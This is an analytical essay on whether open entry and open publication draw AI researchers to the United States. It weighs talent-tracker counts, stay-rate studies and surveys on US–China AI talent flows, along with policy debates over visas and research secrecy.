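# AI talent flows and whether openness draws researchers to the United States

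## The claim that openness brings AI researchers to the United States

A large share of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers in the United States come from abroad, and more of them come from China than from any other foreign country. China is also the United States' main rival in AI. For several years, American officials and researchers have therefore debated whether to restrict what US researchers publish and whom US universities admit and companies hire. Supporters hope that such restrictions will keep American advances from reaching China. Opponents often reply that researchers come to the United States because it is open, and that a less open country would lose the people who make the advances.

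"Openness" has two meanings in this dispute. *Open entry* means foreign students and researchers can enter the United States, study, work and stay. *Open publication* means researchers publicly release their papers, code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are all anyone needs to run it). A *closure* is any step that reduces either kind of openness.

US policy toward foreign talent has been mixed in 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a license to release two of them to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on June 30. In August the White House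 published a science strategy that promises to attract and retain "top-tier global talent." Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) contrasts that promise with the previous year's National Security Strategy, which rejected the search for "global talent" as a reason to open the American labor market. The White House also wants tighter limits on the transfer of AI know-how to China. The administration has adopted a four-year limit on student visas and proposed a $100,000 fee on applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, according to the American Institute of Physics's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026).

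### The talent argument in three steps

Set out as premises, the argument against closure runs as follows:

1. AI research in the United States depends on foreign researchers, many of them from China.
2. Those researchers come, and stay, because American research is open.
3. Closure would therefore cost the United States more than it would cost China.

Two research groups supply most of the numbers behind the first premise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, studies AI and national security, partly through surveys and career records. Just Security cites CSET's estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. MacroPolo is the think tank of the Paulson Institute, which promotes constructive ties between the United States and China. Its Global AI Talent Tracker follows researchers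 who publish at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) explain in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that the tracker uses the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as a rough proxy for origin. By that measure, 27 percent of the sampled researchers at US institutions in 2019 came from China and 31 percent from the United States.

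Company rosters offer similar evidence. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 researchers it named as joining were immigrants, and seven came from China, according to Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. The first premise is fairly well supported, and people who favor restriction mostly don't dispute it.

The second premise mixes up two senses of openness. If "open" refers to entry, the premise is close to a truism, since a researcher who cannot get a visa cannot come, though it is harder to say how many people a fee or a long delay would deter. If "open" refers to publication, the premise is a claim about what researchers want from a job, and it could easily be false.

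Some prominent AI research leaders have said that openness helps them recruit. In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, told an audience in London that the company attracted researchers by letting them publish. Business Insider quotes his explanation that "the currency of the career as a scientist is the intellectual impact," so an employer who demands secrecy ruins the career. In December of that year Apple, until then famously secretive, announced that it would let its AI researchers publish. Its research director, Russ Salakhutdinov, said the aim was to attract and retain talent, according to SiliconANGLE (2016). These are statements by recruiters about a period when nearly everyone in the field published. They show what employers believed about the job market in 2016, firmly enough in Apple's case to change its policy.

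Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. They kept hiring from all over the world. Anthropic alone had 219 approved H-1B workers between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. In an October 2026 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, it warned that immigration policy could hurt its ability to recruit, as reported by Rahman (2026) in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. So an employer can depend heavily on open immigration while publishing little of its research. Researchers can also be free to publish but not to stay in the country. A doctoral student who has published freely still has to go home after reaching the visa rule's four-year limit and failing to get an extension.

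The labs' experience does not settle the question for the whole country, because the labs do not train most of the people they hire. Foreign AI workers often arrive as students, and students build their reputations on published papers. A handful of companies may be able to recruit while keeping their work secret only because universities still publish openly. But the labs' experience does show that evidence about visas is not a substitute for evidence about papers. Arguing that US labs should publish their methods because many Chinese researchers work in California confuses openness to immigration with openness about research.

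The third premise needs even more support. The first two, if true, establish that the United States loses something through closure, but not how much or how that compares with what China would lose.

### Defenders and critics

In the Quincy Institute's March 2026 brief *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Denis Simon, a scholar of Chinese science policy, argues that restricting the inflow of foreign talent weakens the United States more than China, because the US system relies on that inflow and China's does not. He describes a "capture effect" in which American universities attract strong foreign students and put them to work in research teams. Many then stay through their most productive years, and US firms and universities turn their work into patents, papers and companies. Even those who eventually leave have spent years contributing to American labs.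 Simon says restriction also gives China a stronger reason to build up its own training and research, and removes a way for American scientists to see what their Chinese colleagues are working on.

Simon's proposal, "smart openness," keeps education and fundamental research open by default and adds safeguards in defined sensitive areas, such as military uses of AI. Most of the supporting evidence consists of enrollments, work visas, and the high share of Chinese science and engineering PhDs who remain in the United States. This evidence shows that people came and stayed, but it does not isolate the reason. Simon lists several attractions of American universities besides the freedom to publish, including strong peer review and closeness to technology companies. The claim that the United States would lose more than China is a judgment made without estimating either loss.

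The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party sees the same exchanges as a leak. Its report *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) identified about 1,400 papers, published between June 2023 and June 2025, that acknowledged Defense Department support and involved Chinese partners. Just over half involved institutions tied to China's defense research and industrial base. Some defense officials hold that fundamental research should stay open if it is neither classified nor controlled. The committee disagrees, arguing that scientific openness in democracies rests on reciprocal trust, whereas Chinese institutions answer to a state that directs research toward military and economic goals. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill that would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with foreign adversary-controlled entities that pose a security risk. Such a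 bill would restrict whom Americans may work with, but it would not stop an all-American team from publishing results that Chinese readers could download.

Moolenaar has also attacked open entry. In a *Letter to Dr. Mung Chiang (President of Purdue University)* (2025), he called the student visa system a "Trojan horse" and cited a Harvard study in which only 25 percent of Chinese graduate students intended to immigrate to the United States or another Western country. That number seems at odds with Simon's figures, but it covers the plans of graduate students in general, while Simon's figures cover where PhDs actually ended up. In the same letter, Moolenaar complains that universities help China by "failing to retain these skilled individuals." He and Simon therefore agree that a graduate who stays is a gain for the United States, but they disagree about how many stay and about what the others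 take home.

Aschenbrenner is concerned with methods rather than people. A lab's "algorithmic secrets" are the techniques that let it train a better model with the same computing power, and Aschenbrenner estimates that they could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute to whoever holds them. Some object that tight security would slow American labs down. Aschenbrenner replies that progressing at 90 percent of the pace and keeping the results as a national advantage is better than having no advantage because rivals steal everything. Another objection, from the talent argument, is that researchers may not want to work under such conditions. Aschenbrenner's measures for the most dangerous systems include security clearances, constant monitoring and reduced freedom to leave. The US government grants clearances almost exclusively to citizens, so a lab on this plan would exclude most foreign researchers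 whatever their visas allowed. With more moderate secrecy, a lab could easily restrict publication and still hire foreign researchers.

Others want to make immigration easier while keeping AI secrets protected. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues for easier immigration on national security grounds. It also suggests that the Defense Department identify people at Chinese AI labs worth recruiting, on the model of Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War. Neither proposal requires publishing research. Just Security argues for graded vetting inside the labs. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who work with unreleased models or test for weapons-related abilities would have their foreign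 contacts examined more closely, and the few who could copy a model's weights would face the strictest review.

### What a closure costs and what it buys

The dispute comes down to a comparison of two quantities. The first is the loss of researchers:

*Loss = N × d × v*

Here *N* is the number of researchers who would otherwise come or stay, *d* is how much the closure lowers the probability that they do so, and *v* is their average contribution. On these terms, the closure is worthwhile if the value of what it denies to China is greater than the loss.

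A hypothetical example shows how much depends on *d*. Suppose that 10,000 foreign researchers each have a 90 percent chance of staying. If a closure lowers that chance to 85 percent, the country loses 500 of them, but if the chance falls to 50 percent, the country loses 4,000, even though *N* is the same.

The size of *d* depends on the kind of closure. A complete ban on entry reduces to zero the probability that a researcher it covers will come. For a limit on publication, LeCun's account of scientific careers implies a large *d*, while the recruiting success of secretive labs implies a small one, at least for the people those labs hire. Individual departures are weak evidence about the size of *d*, because a researcher who leaves a lab may stay in the country. Metz and Tan report that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic partly because its executives had publicly labeled China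 a security threat, but Yao went to Google, so the United States did not lose a researcher.

The contribution *v* is no simpler to estimate. It should be net of what a replacement would have done. Moolenaar suggests that Chinese students may take places from qualified Americans, and to the extent that he is right, the loss from each absent student is smaller. Simon replies that they filled places for which there were too few Americans, and that the country has shown little sign of investing enough to replace them. An average can also mislead when a few people contribute a great deal. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, was among the small number of Chinese researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who had gone back by 2025, and his company's Kimi models now compete with American ones. A loss of that kind counts twice, because the United States loses the work and China gains it.

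The formula leaves out the burden that secrecy places on researchers who stay. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes five levels of protection for a lab's methods. The lower levels resemble ordinary good practice. The top two may require isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and would probably change how a lab works day to day.

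The same study provides a way to convert Aschenbrenner's estimate into time. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, an advantage worth 10 times the compute is a lead in methods of a little over two years, and one worth 100 times is a lead of nearly four and a half. The economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks that pushing out Chinese researchers could squander the American lead, gives dates on Noahpinion that suggest a smaller gap. A Chinese model released in August 2026, about seven months after the first version of Anthropic's Mythos finished training, scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on one cybersecurity test but lower on others. At the RAND study's rate, seven months is equivalent to less than a doubling of compute. This comparison is crude because the gap between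 two models also reflects chips and data, and Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that the lead is short because the secrets leak.

How much China gains from a leaked method also depends on how soon its own researchers would have found it and whether they have the compute and engineering skill to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress the need for compute and skill, which creates a problem for anyone who wants to protect American methods by turning Chinese researchers away. Researchers who are turned away and go to work in China make it better able to use the methods that still leak.

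Head counts, including MacroPolo's, supply only the first quantity in the formula, *N*. Even for *N* they are incomplete, because a count of the foreign researchers now in the United States leaves out next year's arrivals. Head counts also don't show whether researchers came for the freedom to publish, for the salary, or because a former classmate was already there.

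## MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker

MacroPolo published the first edition of its Global AI Talent Tracker in June 2020. It sampled 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference and looked up where they had gone to college and graduate school and where they now worked. Because NeurIPS accepts about one paper in five, MacroPolo treated these researchers as roughly the top 20 percent in AI and called them "top-tier." That label is a little generous, because the acceptance rate applies to papers rather than people, and a doctoral student who ran some of the experiments counts as much as the professor who led the project.

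### What the 2020 edition found

According to MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), US institutions employed about 59 percent of these researchers, Chinese institutions 10.6 percent and European ones 10.2 percent. But China was the largest source of researchers, based on where they earned their undergraduate degrees. It accounted for 29 percent of the sample, compared with 20 percent for the United States. Of the Chinese-origin researchers, 56 percent were in the United States and 34 percent were in China.

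Most of the foreign researchers at American institutions had first come for graduate school. MacroPolo found that 88 percent of the Chinese-origin researchers who had finished graduate study in the United States still worked there, and that 10 percent had gone back to China. This measure is less precise than a stay rate, the share of graduates still in the country a fixed number of years later, which CSET has measured for much larger groups. MacroPolo's figure combines recent graduates with longtime researchers, and it covers only people who were still publishing at a top conference, so it excludes graduates who went home and left research.

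### The visa hypothetical

MacroPolo then used the sample to estimate what stricter visa rules might do. In 2020, U.S. policymakers were debating a ban on visas for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. In the harshest case MacroPolo considered, the government would revoke the visas and immigration status of every Chinese-origin researcher. The United States would lose 29 percent of its top-tier researchers, China would more than double its number, and the American lead over China would shrink by two-thirds.

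Out of every 100 researchers in the sample, 59 worked at US institutions and about 11 at Chinese ones. If 29 percent of the US group, or 17 people, moved to China, the US would have 42 and China 28. The gap would fall from 48 to 14, or by about 70 percent, which is close to MacroPolo's figure.

MacroPolo is open about its main assumption, that everyone affected returns to the country of their undergraduate degree. About half of the result depends on this assumption. If the same 17 people moved to Canada or Britain instead, the American lead over China would fall by only 35 percent, to 31.

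The exercise also assumes an expulsion, which sets *d* in the loss formula, the drop in the probability that a researcher comes or stays, to its maximum. A visa fee or a longer wait would lower that probability by much less, and a limit on publication would not force anyone to leave. MacroPolo's 29 percent is therefore best read as an estimate of how many people are at stake and an upper limit on the immediate loss.

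In a milder scenario, the government revokes only the visas of Chinese students, and the number of top-tier students in the United States falls by 32 percent. MacroPolo's figures imply that students made up about three in ten of the US researchers, so the immediate loss would be about a tenth of the national total. But most foreign researchers arrive as students, so a country that turned students away would keep losing future professors and engineers every year.

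### The 2023 update

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the analysis with authors from NeurIPS 2022. The share of Chinese origin had risen from 29 to 47 percent. US institutions now employed 42 percent of the sample and Chinese institutions 28 percent.

The hypothetical expulsion would produce those numbers, but no expulsion had taken place. Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions had not become scarcer relative to the field as a whole, since they made up about 16 percent of the whole sample in both years. They were 27 percent of the US-based researchers in 2019 (0.59 × 0.27 ≈ 0.16) and 38 percent in 2022 (0.42 × 0.38 ≈ 0.16). The 38 percent figure appears in *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, WRAL TechWire's reprint of a New York Times article on the update.

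Chinese-origin authors working in the United States made up 16 percent of the sample in both 2019 and 2022. Their share of all Chinese-origin authors fell from 55 percent to 34 percent because the group working in China grew.

Most of the 17-point fall in the US share came from researchers who were neither Chinese nor American by origin. They made up 42 percent of the US-based group in 2019 and 25 percent in 2022. Those based in the United States fell from about 25 percent of the whole sample to between 10 and 11 percent, which accounts for 14 of the 17 points. American-origin researchers account for nearly all of the rest. MacroPolo noticed part of this pattern in India. Almost all Indian-origin researchers had gone abroad in 2019, but a fifth were working in India by 2022. The argument about closure is mostly about Chinese researchers, but the tracker recorded the biggest relative decline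 among researchers from neither China nor the United States.

### Counts for 2025

MacroPolo has since closed and said it would publish no new work on its site. But its archive address now carries a "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which puts the share of Chinese researchers staying in China in 2019 at 16 percent, while MacroPolo's original figure was 34 percent. The numbers in Version 3.0 are not a reliable continuation of the series.

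Two other groups have continued this work. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers by almost 4,000 authors. In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a larger count, *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. Ma was MacroPolo's managing director and now heads Carnegie China. The table compares The Economist's results with MacroPolo's. The last two percentage rows are calculated from the rows above them.

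| | 2019 (MacroPolo) | 2022 (MacroPolo) | 2025 (The Economist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin share of all authors | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Share of all authors at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Chinese-origin share of US-based authors | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Chinese-origin and US-based, share of all authors | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| US-based share of Chinese-origin authors | 55% | 34% | 22% |
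| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | about 5,250 |

By 2025, the share of NeurIPS authors who were of Chinese origin and worked in the United States had fallen from 16 percent to 11 percent. Their number probably still grew, but more slowly than the total number of authors. NeurIPS accepted nearly four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, and if the number of authors grew at the same rate, the United States had about two and a half times as many Chinese-origin authors as before. By the same rough estimate, the number working in China grew about thirteenfold.

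The Carnegie count shows the same shift. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports Carnegie's finding that between 2022 and 2025, the share of top researchers working in China rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent, while the US share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. The Economist puts China at 37 percent and the United States at 32. Carnegie's US figure for 2022 is also four points above MacroPolo's for the same conference, so a gap of a few points between studies shouldn't carry much weight.

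The Economist and Carnegie found similar shares of Chinese-origin authors working in China. The Economist puts the share at about a third in 2019, 58 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2025. Carnegie found 57 percent in 2022 and 69 percent in 2025, among 10,280 authors, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary on a Chinese news portal.

China's gains come almost entirely from keeping its own graduates. The Economist's figures imply that well over 90 percent of the authors working in China also went to college there. The United States still attracts far more foreigners than China does. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

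### Following the researchers who had already come

The snapshots cover different authors in different years, so they can't show whether individual researchers left. Sheehan and Zhuang therefore followed up on the 100 Chinese-origin researchers among the original 675 who were at US institutions in 2019. (That is slightly fewer than the 16 percent above implies, perhaps because MacroPolo could not trace every author's degree.) In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. US institutions lost a little over 2 percent of the group a year, during a period of visa trouble and political suspicion.

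Of the 87 who remained, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Many had moved from universities to companies during years when the leading labs were publishing less. This fits poorly with the idea that freedom to publish is what keeps researchers in the country, but the evidence is weak because some large companies still publish a good deal and Sheehan and Zhuang did not record how much each person was free to publish.

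A figure from The Economist seems to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's. In 2019, 12 percent of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China, and by 2025 the share was 28 percent. But this group includes people who studied anywhere outside China, such as Britain or Singapore, and only those who published at NeurIPS in the year in question. The returnees' share therefore rises if graduates who join secretive labs in San Francisco stop publishing while those who become professors in Beijing continue. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by looking up people's jobs whether or not they had published again. However, all 100 people in their sample had already settled into American research by 2019, so we can infer little from their behavior about a 22-year-old in Beijing who is deciding where to apply. Sheehan and Zhuang think the United States has retained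 established researchers but may be losing some of its appeal to those just starting out.

*Research and Development* (2026), part of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that moves to the United States by people who research or develop AI have fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. The chart beside that claim shows *net* flow, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines mobility as arrivals minus departures, so the decline does not show how many people still arrive. On this measure, the US figure fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, as a twelve-month rolling average.

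Net arrivals can fall sharply even when total arrivals fall only moderately. In an invented example, 400 researchers arrive in one year and 270 leave, and the next year 270 arrive and 244 leave. The net gain falls from 130 to 26, or by 80 percent, while arrivals fall by about a third. The AI Index reports that actual flows in both directions are shrinking. More researchers in the data still moved to the United States in 2025 than left it, and they joined about 220,000 already there. A weak flow would take years to change that total much.

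The appendix raises two further problems. Zeki, the company that supplies the data, covers AI talent in 21 countries, but China is not one of them. The 89 percent therefore doesn't measure the movements of Chinese researchers, who are central to the dispute over closure. Zeki also relies on people's online career profiles. When a profile is out of date, Stanford HAI explains, Zeki assumes that the person still lives at their last known residence. Someone who moved in 2025 and hasn't updated their profile is therefore counted as not having moved, which would make recent flows in both directions look smaller than they were. The delay can't easily account for the whole decline, because the two percentages imply that net flow had already dropped to about 130 by 2024, well below its 2022 peak. But it is a reason to wait for another year's data before relying on the 80 percent.

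### How far to trust the tracker

The undergraduate degree is a workable but imperfect proxy for origin. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a smaller forerunner of the tracker, acknowledged that a researcher born in China who went to college in the United States would usually count as American. The proxy also ignores later changes in citizenship. A professor who left Beijing in 1995 and became a US citizen still counts as Chinese-origin, although revoking visas would not affect them. This is another reason the 29 percent in the visa hypothetical is somewhat high.

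A researcher's workplace can also be ambiguous. The forerunner assigned companies to the country of their headquarters, so it counted staff of Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing, as working for an American institution. The 2020 edition kept this rule when it described who works at US institutions, but used physical location to track where Chinese-origin researchers had gone. The headquarters rule would classify the ResNet paper as American research, although Kaiming He and his colleagues wrote it while at the Beijing lab. 凤凰网, citing Nature, describes the paper as the most cited research of this century. The two rules produce nearly the same result for 2019, since 56 percent of 29 percent is also 16 percent.

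If the 675 researchers were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about four points either way for the US share of 59 percent and about seven for the 56 percent of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States. The jump in Chinese origin from 29 to 47 percent is far too large to be chance. The steady 16 percent is less certain, because the true share could have moved by three or four points between the two editions without showing up in the samples. Estimates for small subgroups are less reliable still. The forerunner's estimate that 78 percent of US-trained Chinese researchers stayed in the country rested on 11 people out of 14, with a margin of 22 points, so the rise to 88 percent a year later is weak evidence of a trend.

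A larger sample would fix that, but it would still miss researchers who have stopped publishing. The AI Index counts the 100 most cited AI papers of each year, and the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies meanwhile built more than 90 percent of the notable new models of 2025. The count of six probably leaves out some joint work with universities, since Google's researchers contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, and the figures are worldwide rather than American. Still, the decline is clear enough, and it distorts comparisons between the United States and China. The Economist points out that American talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive labs, while Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion and Chinese companies release their work more readily.

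A fairly small number of researchers missing from the conference data could change the ranking. The Economist's sample of 600 papers had almost 4,000 authors, which implies about 35,000 for all of NeurIPS 2025, and fewer once people with several papers are counted only once. China's five-point lead over the United States is therefore at most about 1,750 researchers. The Economist also examined 483 contributors to one OpenAI model, GPT-5. That list includes marketing and design staff, but it suggests that uncounted researchers at a handful of American labs could make up a good part of the difference. Chinese labs also have researchers who don't publish, and no one has counted either group.

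It is also not known how many of the hidden researchers in America are Chinese. In The Economist's analysis, 15 percent of GPT-5 contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but according to a leaked list, half of Meta's new superintelligence team was from China. The 11 percent in the table could be slightly too low or far too low, depending on which team is more typical.

The tracker measures talent by NeurIPS authorship, which is a serious flaw when studying whether open publication attracts researchers. If every American lab stopped publishing and no researchers left the country, the US share of NeurIPS authors would fall, and the tracker would record a loss of talent.

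## CSET's studies of who stays, who leaves and why

CSET tracked people who had earned AI doctorates at US universities, whether or not they went into research, whereas MacroPolo started from conference papers. For *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), CSET collected the career histories of about 2,000 recent graduates. Around 90 percent of the foreign graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. Among Chinese graduates, 91 percent stayed that long, compared with about 75 percent of Europeans. Of the graduates who left, fewer than one in five went to China, and most of the others went to US allies and partners such as Britain, Canada and Singapore.

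The five-year figures are probably based on far fewer than 2,000 careers. CSET's later papers describe the group as graduates of top-ranked programs from 2014 to 2018. If so, only the 2014 class had graduated at least five years before the study appeared in December 2019.

A much larger study, *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022), covers all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). It estimates from a National Science Foundation survey that 77 percent of the roughly 178,000 foreign students who earned STEM doctorates in the United States between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in February 2017. The share was 90 percent for the 55,000 Chinese graduates. It was 96 percent for the Chinese graduates of 2000 and 2001, so they were not just working in America for a few years before going home.

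### What the stay rates leave out

The 90 percent figure for Chinese graduates is almost ten years old. Corrigan and colleagues first tried to use the 2019 survey, which gave the same overall rate of 77 percent. They went back to the 2017 data after the National Science Foundation warned that graduates living abroad had been less likely to respond, which could inflate the stay rates. China's AI industry was much smaller in 2017, and earlier research suggests that graduates are more likely to leave when job prospects at home are good. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) follow-up of 100 Chinese-origin researchers is more recent, but those researchers already had positions at US institutions in 2019.

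The 2017 survey is also limited evidence of how graduates respond to worse immigration rules. Corrigan and colleagues cite a projection that an Indian who applied for a common type of green card in 2020 could expect to wait more than 80 years. Although 87 percent of Indian graduates were still in the country in 2017, this doesn't show that such long waits drive few people away, because everyone in the backlog had applied in 2010 or later and many had not yet waited long enough to give up.

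A stay rate also leaves out everyone who never came. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025) consider a scenario in *Brain Freeze* in which new federal policies cut the number of foreign STEM graduates by a third. The stay rate could then hold at 90 percent while the number of people staying fell by a third.

Both studies cover only PhDs, a small minority of foreign students. CSET estimated that US universities graduate about 44,000 foreign master's students and 3,000 foreign PhDs a year in AI-related fields. Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found that across all fields, half of foreign master's graduates and three-quarters of foreign PhDs stay long-term. If those rates hold in AI, about 22,000 master's graduates and 750 PhDs from each year's class leave. Most of the master's graduates won't become leading researchers, but AI companies also need engineers.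 Representative Moolenaar's complaint that universities fail to retain Chinese students may therefore fit master's students much better than PhDs.

Corrigan and colleagues conclude that fears of a "reverse brain drain" to China are largely unfounded, at least for STEM PhDs. That seems right for the years they studied. But as Corrigan acknowledged in Axios' *International STEM graduates stick around the US* (2022), it doesn't settle the security question, because a small number of departures can still matter.

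### The reasons researchers gave

To learn why people stay, CSET also sent a survey to 2,325 people with recent AI doctorates from 20 leading US programs between November 2019 and January 2020, and 254 completed it. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) report in *Career Preferences of AI Talent* that 82 percent of respondents, who could pick up to three reasons, chose a US program for the quality of education and 48 percent for future job opportunities. However, 58 percent of respondents were US citizens, so the 82 percent includes many Americans explaining why they had studied in their own country.

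*Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) examines why 43 respondents had left the United States. Sixty percent called job opportunities abroad extremely relevant to their decision, 57 percent said the same of family, and 33 percent said the same of the US immigration system. About another quarter called immigration somewhat relevant. When CSET asked for their main reasons in their own words, before showing them a list, only 23 percent mentioned immigration.

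The 33 percent is only 14 respondents, with a margin of error of about 14 points, and the 23 percent is only ten. For readers interested in China, a worse problem is that the survey contains little information about why people return there. CSET could not find working email addresses for many of the graduates it wanted to survey. Of those graduates, 17 percent were working in China, compared with 1 percent of those whose addresses it found.

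The survey included 21 people born in China, 15 of whom said they were at least somewhat likely to move back at some point. Their answers can't be compared directly with a 91 percent stay rate, because "at some point" covers a whole career and people often don't act on such plans. The same caution applies to complaints about immigration. Among non-citizens working in the United States, 60 percent reported significant difficulties with the immigration system. More than three-quarters of that group said the difficulties made them more likely to leave, though all of them were still in the country when they answered.

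*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports a separate survey that also reached researchers outside the United States. The survey went to 3,030 people who had published papers at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading AI conference, and 524 responded in September and October 2019. Of those living outside the United States, 58 percent saw a better than one-in-four chance of moving there within three years. Britain came next at 35 percent, followed by Canada at 28 percent. China appealed mainly to people who had gone to college there, 53 percent of whom saw a similar chance of moving there.

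Zwetsloot and colleagues also asked which factors mattered when respondents considered moving to another country. Respondents could choose as many as they liked:

| Factor | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Good professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
| Friends, family or other personal relations there | 60% |
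| Ease of immigration, or incentives to move | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties in the current country | 24% |

The ranking shows how many people care about each factor, but not how much they care. Someone who ticked both "lifestyle" and "ease of immigration" might put up with a dull city but not with a visa that excludes a spouse. The 24 percent also understates the problem for foreigners in the United States, because it includes citizens living in their own countries. Among US residents who had gone to college elsewhere, 40 percent selected immigration difficulties.

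In answer to a different question, 69 percent of all respondents living in the United States called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to high-quality AI research in the country. The figure was 44 percent in Britain, 29 percent in Canada, and between 10 and 18 percent in Switzerland, China, Germany and France. A large share of researchers worry about visas, though jobs and family seem to matter more to those who leave.

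### Nobody asked about publishing

The table lists every factor that Zwetsloot and colleagues offered, apart from "other" and "none of the above." Neither freedom to publish nor an open research culture is among them. Their list of obstacles to good research covers three kinds of funding shortage, visas, startups, a lack of top researchers and labs, and an unfavorable political climate, but not secrecy or limits on publication.

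CSET makes its full questionnaire available only on request, but its two reports name the factors it asked respondents to weigh when choosing a job: growth opportunities, colleagues and professional culture, research interests, technical challenges, location, salary, social impact, family and friends, access to computing power and data, and immigration concerns. The factor closest to publishing is "the ability to pursue research interests," which between 64 and 70 percent of respondents considered extremely important. But a researcher at a secretive lab may be free to choose what to work on without being free to tell others about it. None of the reasons CSET reports for studying in the United States, or for leaving it, concerns publishing either.

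These surveys can neither support nor refute the claim that researchers come to the United States because they can publish there. Respondents had no chance to rank publishing, so the results don't show that it ranks below lifestyle or salary. Some respondents may have had publishing in mind when they chose "professional opportunities" or "professional culture," but there is no way to tell how many.

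Respondents could have written about publishing in the "other" box, but neither team reports that anyone did. This is only slight evidence that publishing was not among the first things they thought of, because few people use such boxes. When CSET asked why respondents had chosen a US doctorate, only 7 percent chose "other," and they mostly wrote about particular programs or money.

Even an explicit option for freedom to publish might not have revealed much in 2019. AI researchers could then publish freely in the United States, Canada, Britain and China, so even those who valued that freedom highly had little reason to cite it when choosing between countries. To learn how much a limit on publication would deter researchers, a survey would have to offer jobs with different publication rules and salaries, for instance at a secretive lab in California and an open one in Toronto. The surveys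 therefore give some idea of how visas affect *d* in the loss formula, but no idea of how publication rules affect it.

### Those who leave

CSET's studies observe graduates at one moment or over a few years, but *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows careers for much longer. The researchers matched the dissertations of people who earned US STEM doctorates between 1980 and 2019 with their later papers, and used the institutions named on those papers to identify where they worked. About 10 percent had left the United States within five years, and 25 percent within 15. In AI, the 15-year figure was between 20 and 30 percent. Since the data end in 2024, anyone with a 15-year record had graduated by 2009, before the current AI boom.

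Shvadron and colleagues consider their results consistent with the earlier surveys, but their 25 percent leaving rate is a share of all graduates, including Americans, while Corrigan and colleagues' 77 percent staying rate covers only foreign graduates. Shvadron and colleagues note that the 15-year leaving rate is about half the foreign share of each class, so if every leaver were foreign, about half of all foreign graduates would be gone after 15 years. Corrigan and colleagues found that only 27 percent of the foreign graduates of 2000 to 2003 had left by 2017. For both findings to hold, roughly one in five American PhDs would also have had to move abroad, which seems unlikely.

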